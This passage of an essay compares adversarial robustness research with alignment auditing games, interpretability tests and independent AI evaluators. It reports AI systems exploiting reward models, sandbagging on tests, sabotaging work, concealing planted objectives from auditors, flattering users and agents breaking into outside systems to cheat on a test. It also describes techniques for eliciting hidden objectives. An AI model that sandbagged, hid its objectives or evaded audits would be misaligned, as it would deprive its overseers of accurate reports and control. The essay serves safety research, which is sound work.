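Supporters of security mindset answer that training is a search for whatever scores well, so even without any intent to deceive, it may find behavior that earns a high score for the wrong reason. They therefore want developers to ask how each proposal could fail.

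### What the robustness record adds

Research on image classifiers strongly supports Yudkowsky's point about optimization. Networks that withstood heavy random noise failed completely under much smaller deliberate changes. Defenses that hid their gradients resembled the hidden password file, because the adversarial examples still existed and attackers could find them by searching another way. Randomized smoothing is more like the one-way hash, because its guarantee holds however well the attacker searches.

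The record fits other parts of Yudkowsky's case less well. Adversarial training, the most successful practical defense, is close to ordinary paranoia, since developers generate attacks and train the network to resist them. The dialogues also treat security mindset as a rare talent that is hard to teach, whereas Carlini described much of his work breaking defenses as mechanical. Yudkowsky could reply that finding attacks is easier than designing a system that relies on fewer assumptions. The small number of defenses that have held up is consistent with that.

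The skeptics are right that breaking published work teaches researchers most when everyone can tell whether an attack has succeeded. With images, researchers could check that the attack stayed within a set limit on pixel changes and that the classifier's label was wrong. Alignment researchers often have no equivalent test. Image classifiers also show that a system can be useful without worst-case robustness, because an undefended network still labels nearly all ordinary pictures correctly.

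The comparison between 99% security and 99% alignment depends on whether anything searches for the 1% of cases that fail. Suppose a safety check wrongly approves 1% of bad plans. If an AI system proposes one bad plan, the check has a 99% chance of catching it. If the system generates 100 bad plans and uses any that pass, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, provided the errors are independent. This can happen without hostile intent. The two sides therefore need to settle how strongly training selects for behavior that gets past the checks developers rely on.

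### Carlini's warning

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini told alignment researchers not to choose a problem that is "a strict superset of the adversarial example problem". If they did, he said, "you're going to lose". A problem is a superset if solving it would also require solving adversarial examples. For instance, guaranteeing that a chatbot will never explain how to build a bomb, whatever a user types, requires robustness to every possible prompt. A guarantee about how the chatbot answers typical users is weaker but may be achievable.

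Carlini said there were many ways to avoid the trap, but he did not describe any. He also said attacks are worth studying even when no attacker is likely, because if someone trying to make a model deceive its user can't do it, the model won't do it by chance.

A model that resists every attack should also be safe from accidents. But preventing accidents may not require worst-case robustness, because a model that fails under attack may still behave well when nobody attacks it.

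An audience member suggested that text might be easier to defend than images, and Carlini agreed that it might be. An image classifier takes roughly a million continuous numbers as input, while a prompt might contain a thousand words, each from about 100,000 options, which still allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts. He was more concerned that nobody would know whether a defense had worked, because he did not think anyone could test a language model defense the way he could test an image defense.

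### Helpers that can be fooled

FAR.AI's 2023 paper *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argued that most alignment plans already depend on robustness, because developers usually plan to train or check their main AI system using other AI systems. Such a plan can fail if the main system learns to exploit those systems' mistakes. FAR.AI's researchers rated several approaches by how able the main system would be to exploit them and how much incentive it would have.

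| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on scores from a model of human preferences | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge difficult work | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Repeatedly amplifying an imitation-trained model with copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
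| Tools that only test or inspect the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The ratings are subjective, but they are based on how training works. When a helper's score is the training signal, training favors any behavior that raises the score, including behavior that exploits an error. The essay mentions reward models (systems trained to predict human approval) that gave high scores to gibberish. Developers limit this by penalizing the main system for moving too far from its original behavior. People can be fooled too, as when a training process produced a system that only appeared to grasp an object.

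The main system need not be more sophisticated than the helper to fool it. In the Go experiments, an opponent that started with no skill learned to beat KataGo after as little as 0.3% of KataGo's training time. Training a system to imitate humans is safer because the system is not rewarded for fooling a judge, but it limits the system to roughly human performance.

Inspection tools put less pressure on the helper, as long as developers use them only for a final check. But a company that has spent heavily on a system is unlikely to discard it after one failed test. If the company keeps adjusting the training until the system passes, it may end up selecting a system whose faults the tool can't detect. Researchers who repeatedly adjusted a defense until it did well under AutoAttack would run a similar risk.

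FAR.AI's researchers estimated a 20% chance that someone solves adversarial robustness before transformative AI, a 45% chance that someone solves it afterwards, and a 35% chance that nobody ever does. They set a low bar, counting the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. Their estimate implies an 80% chance that the first transformative systems will have exploitable helper systems. These figures are guesses from March 2023 and are not based on a model or dataset.

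One objection is that training on human feedback needs much less robustness than this argument assumes. A reward model only has to be accurate about the behavior the main system currently produces. If the system starts exploiting an error, people can notice, correct the reward model and continue training. Poor robustness then means developers need more human feedback, which costs money but isn't necessarily dangerous. Some newer methods train directly on human preferences, so they have no separate reward model to exploit.

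FAR.AI argues that the number of corrections could become enormous if people have to point out most errors individually. Adversarial training gives this worry some support, because it also corrects errors repeatedly, and attackers can still fool even the best of the resulting networks. The comparison is imperfect, because those attacks come after training has ended, while people can keep correcting a reward model for as long as they use it. Continued correction also depends on people noticing the errors. That is a reasonable assumption for everyday requests but much less so for scalable oversight, which is intended for work that people can't judge unaided.

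FAR.AI prefers what it calls fault-tolerant alignment, methods that still work when a helper has flaws. Developers could correct a helper each time the main system exploits it, then retrain the main system from an earlier checkpoint. The helper would then only have to resist exploits it had already been corrected for. Developers could also prevent the main system from querying the tools that inspect it, or use several different kinds of helpers and investigate whenever any one of them raises an alarm.

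This agrees with Carlini's advice to choose a problem that does not require solving adversarial examples. It also follows the principle behind storing a hash, because the plan no longer depends on a helper that can't be fooled. Using several helpers still relies on the assumption that they won't all fail together, and adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another. Outsiders can test that assumption on existing models, which they can't do with the sharp left turn.

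## Testing safety methods with an opponent or a known answer

Zimmermann and colleagues tested attacks on image classifiers by planting adversarial examples and checking whether the attacks found them. Safety researchers now use a similar method to test alignment audits, which are searches for goals or habits that a model's developer did not intend. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and a second team looks for the flaw without knowing what it is. The first team can then tell the second what it missed, which nobody can do after an ordinary audit.

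### A model with a planted objective

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had a hidden objective of scoring well with reward models, which developers use in training to predict human approval. Three of the four teams that searched for this objective found it.

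Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a public copy using Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They trained it on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that recommend films. They then trained it to exploit most of those biases, and it also began to exploit the ones they had left out of this stage. This suggests it had learned a general aim as well as specific habits. Finally, they trained it to stop admitting to the objective when questioned.

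Marks and colleagues had found two ways around that last kind of training, which were to ask the model to write the user's next message or to continue a passage about "the assistant" as if it were someone else. These methods revealed something about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts on the original model, but almost never on the copy. A method that works on one planted flaw can evidently fail on a close imitation, so a single game is weak evidence about audits in general.

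Human teams also can't replay a game once they know the answer, but AI agents can because each run starts fresh. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the original model's objective in 13% of runs. Agents tended to fixate on early guesses, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents succeeded 42% of the time. Tools for looking inside the model and searching its training data were essential. Anthropic acknowledges that it developed the agents on the same game it used to test them. This creates the same risk of overfitting as tuning a defense to AutoAttack.

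### Fifty-six models and a standard score

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. One behavior is to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. An AI agent questions each model, then makes ten guesses about its hidden behavior, and succeeds if any guess is right.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
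|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many texts for the target to continue, written by another model | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the target write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Many forced openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Changes to the target's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools worked without examining the target's internals, but they needed ways of prompting it that an ordinary chat window lacks. They also depended on a second model to write the prompts. When agents had to write their own texts for the target to continue, in two-thirds of runs they never used the tool.

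The agent's success rate varied greatly with how the team had trained the target model. Averaged over all tools, it was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Anyone who tested a tool only on the easiest group would have badly overrated it.

The scores are generous in two ways. Every model has a planted flaw, so the test doesn't penalize agents for raising false alarms. The results also seem to include some models that the team had used to refine its tools. But the team released the models and the agent, so other researchers can repeat the test or replace the agent with a better one, much as they can with RobustBench.

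In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, an essay that predates AuditBench, Samuel Marks argues that researchers should judge auditing tools by how much they improve an agent's score on standard tests. He thinks that without such a measure, alignment researchers defer too much to a few prominent people. Richard Ngo objects that major scientific advances introduce new concepts, which nobody can score against the old ones. In his view, machine learning's focus on scores is why people understand AI systems so poorly. Marks replies that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real. RobustBench partly supports both views, because its scores were trustworthy but covered only some kinds of defense.

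### Auditors against an opponent

Two other games included harmless models, so the auditors could also raise false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities by doing badly on a test. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model.

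| | Sandbagging game | Sabotage game |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed models | 2, which did badly on some tests unless given a password | 3, which sabotaged Anthropic's work |
| Harmless models | 3 | 2 |
| Did the builders try to fool the auditors? | Yes | No |
| Auditors | Three or four people | One person with an automated auditor |
| Time allowed | 160 person-hours, then 80 more | Two hours |
| Models classified correctly | 1 of 5, then 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

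The auditors in the sandbagging game would have done better by calling every model harmless, which would have been right three times out of five. Their opponents had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model's actual answers, so the transcripts contained little evidence of sandbagging. They had also given models distracting habits, such as using double negatives, which made harmless models look suspicious.

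The auditors' most effective method was to train each model on one correct answer from the test. This restored the full ability of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging. Developers may therefore be able to remove sandbagging even when they can't tell which models are doing it. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that underperform for their own reasons.

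Tossing a coin for each model in the sabotage game would have classified all five correctly one time in 32. The automated auditor's overall report identified one of the three saboteurs. The human auditor, Samuel Bowman, identified the other two by reading the transcripts that the program had scored as most worrying. Bowman does similar work in Anthropic's real audits and co-wrote the report, so the test was realistic but not independent.

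The two results differ much as static and adaptive attacks on image defenses did. Anthropic's audit succeeded against models that did not try to hide, and Treutlein and colleagues say that subtler saboteurs, or ones that recognize an audit, still need testing. The sandbagging auditors failed against people who knew what they were facing. Both samples are too small to give a detection rate. The sandbagging game may also be too pessimistic, because its builders could train models directly to deceive, and one that became deceptive by accident might be less skilled at it.

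A model that can tell an audit from real use might behave well only during the audit. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, scored how hard it was to distinguish Petri's audits from real use. Giving Petri real instructions, tools and code raised the average score from 4.6% to 32.8% but did not significantly change how often the models cheated. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) finds that an automated auditor's results can depend on the background material it receives. A company that chooses that material for an audit of its own model can therefore influence the result, even unintentionally.

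### Interpretability tools against simple methods

Some safety researchers hope to understand models by examining their internal activity. One popular tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), is a second network that describes this activity as a combination of a few "features", which researchers then try to name. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, most studies judged SAEs by indirect measures, such as how accurately they reconstructed the original activity, and few had rigorously compared them with standard methods.

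Several teams made such comparisons in 2025. *AxBench*, by Wu and colleagues, tested methods for steering a model, for example by making it bring a given concept into its answers, and found that simple methods did better than SAEs. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried using SAEs to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data, and reported the outcome in *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research*. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that SAEs sometimes beat ordinary methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent gain.

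Those tests measured whether SAEs were useful, and an SAE might not be useful even if its features were real. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested the features themselves, using artificial data whose true features were known. The SAEs recovered only 9% of those true features.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer what they call a partial rebuttal. They used a supervised procedure to select and label the SAE features, and report that on the AxBench test, SAEs then came close to LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to the model. Their reply is a reminder that a poor test can underrate a method as well as overrate it.

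The rebuttal applies less well to audits, because supervision requires knowing which concept to look for, and an auditor may be searching for an unknown flaw. AuditBench is closer to that situation, and SAEs gave its agent little benefit overall. They did help with one model secretly biased against AI regulation, where the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with SAEs and 1 without them. With two of the tools that did not look inside the model, it succeeded in 15. Researchers can still reasonably work on better SAEs, as the *Takeaways* essay argues, without believing that current ones work well.

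Researchers who had invested in SAEs published evidence against them, and those at Google DeepMind changed their priorities as a result. Few builders of image defenses did anything comparable. But the DeepMind team released its findings as informal "snippets" because it did not think they would make a good paper. Novelty bias would also keep such results out of papers, and a team with less freedom to publish informally might not have released them at all.

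### Bounties and rival companies

A company can also pay outsiders to attack its safeguards. Software companies have done this for years, but Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reported that general-purpose AI still lacked comparable incentives and legal protection for outside testers. A bounty pays for a successful attack whether or not the method is new, which would address the main reason so few people attacked image defenses. The company would still choose the target, the rules and the prize, and perhaps whether to publish the result.

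An unclaimed bounty is only as informative as the effort behind it. Suppose that attackers find a way through at an average rate of *r* per hour. The chance that they find nothing in *H* hours is

$$
e^{-rH},
$$

which falls below 5% once *r* exceeds about 3/*H*. After 3,000 hours without a success, a rate of one success per 1,000 hours is still plausible, and 1,000 hours is about six months' work for one person. This also assumes that the participants are as skilled and determined as the attackers the company fears. More participants help, as the crowd in Nasr and colleagues' contest showed by beating an automatic search.

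Rival companies have a different reason to look for faults. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had run its own safety tests on the other's public models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic found examples of "concerning behavior" in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Claude 4 models did worse on jailbreak tests than on some others. Neither company could choose the questions its models faced, and both published their findings. Both had released newer models since the tests, so the results were already somewhat out of date.

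### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with roughly an employee's access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) had argued that auditors who can only query a model miss a great deal, and that they should also see its internal workings and how the company trained and tested it.

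Recent accidents made the argument more urgent. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model could not have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator and stands to gain the access it argues for, but its point about timing is correct.

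Independence has been harder to arrange. Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

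In mid-October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR is to publish the results of its risk assessments. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements in November with four assessors, including Apollo and METR. He welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

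The companies and evaluators have also disagreed about publication. According to sources quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control in early October over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions and that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over whole reports.

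An early example shows how much redaction can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose this removal, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

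Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In remarks quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the missing details could help other companies speed up too. He also said that the assessment was separate from the embedded evaluator program and had begun well before it. His defense of the redactions is reasonable, but readers have to trust METR, whereas anyone could check a break of an image defense.

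Company employees may also hesitate to help evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Whichever account is right, evaluators who depend on employees for information need clear rules about what employees may tell them.

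Embedded evaluators have far better access than most people who attacked image defenses, and they are paid to keep working after a first result. But the companies choose the evaluators and can end the arrangement, whereas when Carlini broke a defense, its authors couldn't stop him from attacking the next one.

### Claims without a decisive test

No auditing game has shown that auditors can find a flaw that arose on its own, because researchers planted the flaw in every case. Marks suggests testing auditors on models whose problems were discovered after release, such as a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for flattering its users. This would provide a known answer without an artificial flaw. It would work only if the auditors had not heard about the problem, and it would leave out any flaw that users never noticed.

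It is also difficult to test whether a model will behave in use as it did under evaluation. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the settings tested. More realistic audits help, but they can't rule out bad behavior in a situation that no auditor thought to create. Audits have no equivalent of the perturbation budget, which limits the inputs a defense must withstand.

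Interpretability researchers face a similar obstacle when they claim to have found everything important inside a real model, because nobody has a complete list of the features in Claude or GPT to check against. Korznikov and colleagues made their own data, so they knew which features it contained and could count the ones their SAEs missed.

Researchers also cannot yet test whether an alignment method will still work on systems much more capable than today's. Results from successive generations of models would be a useful guide only if there is no sudden change of the kind Soares expects.

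Some other claims, such as those about how well a company's complete safeguards work or how much its AI systems are speeding up its research, can be tested only by people with access to confidential evidence. A company that can't publish that evidence could let a second team of evaluators examine it independently and publish whether they reach the same conclusion.
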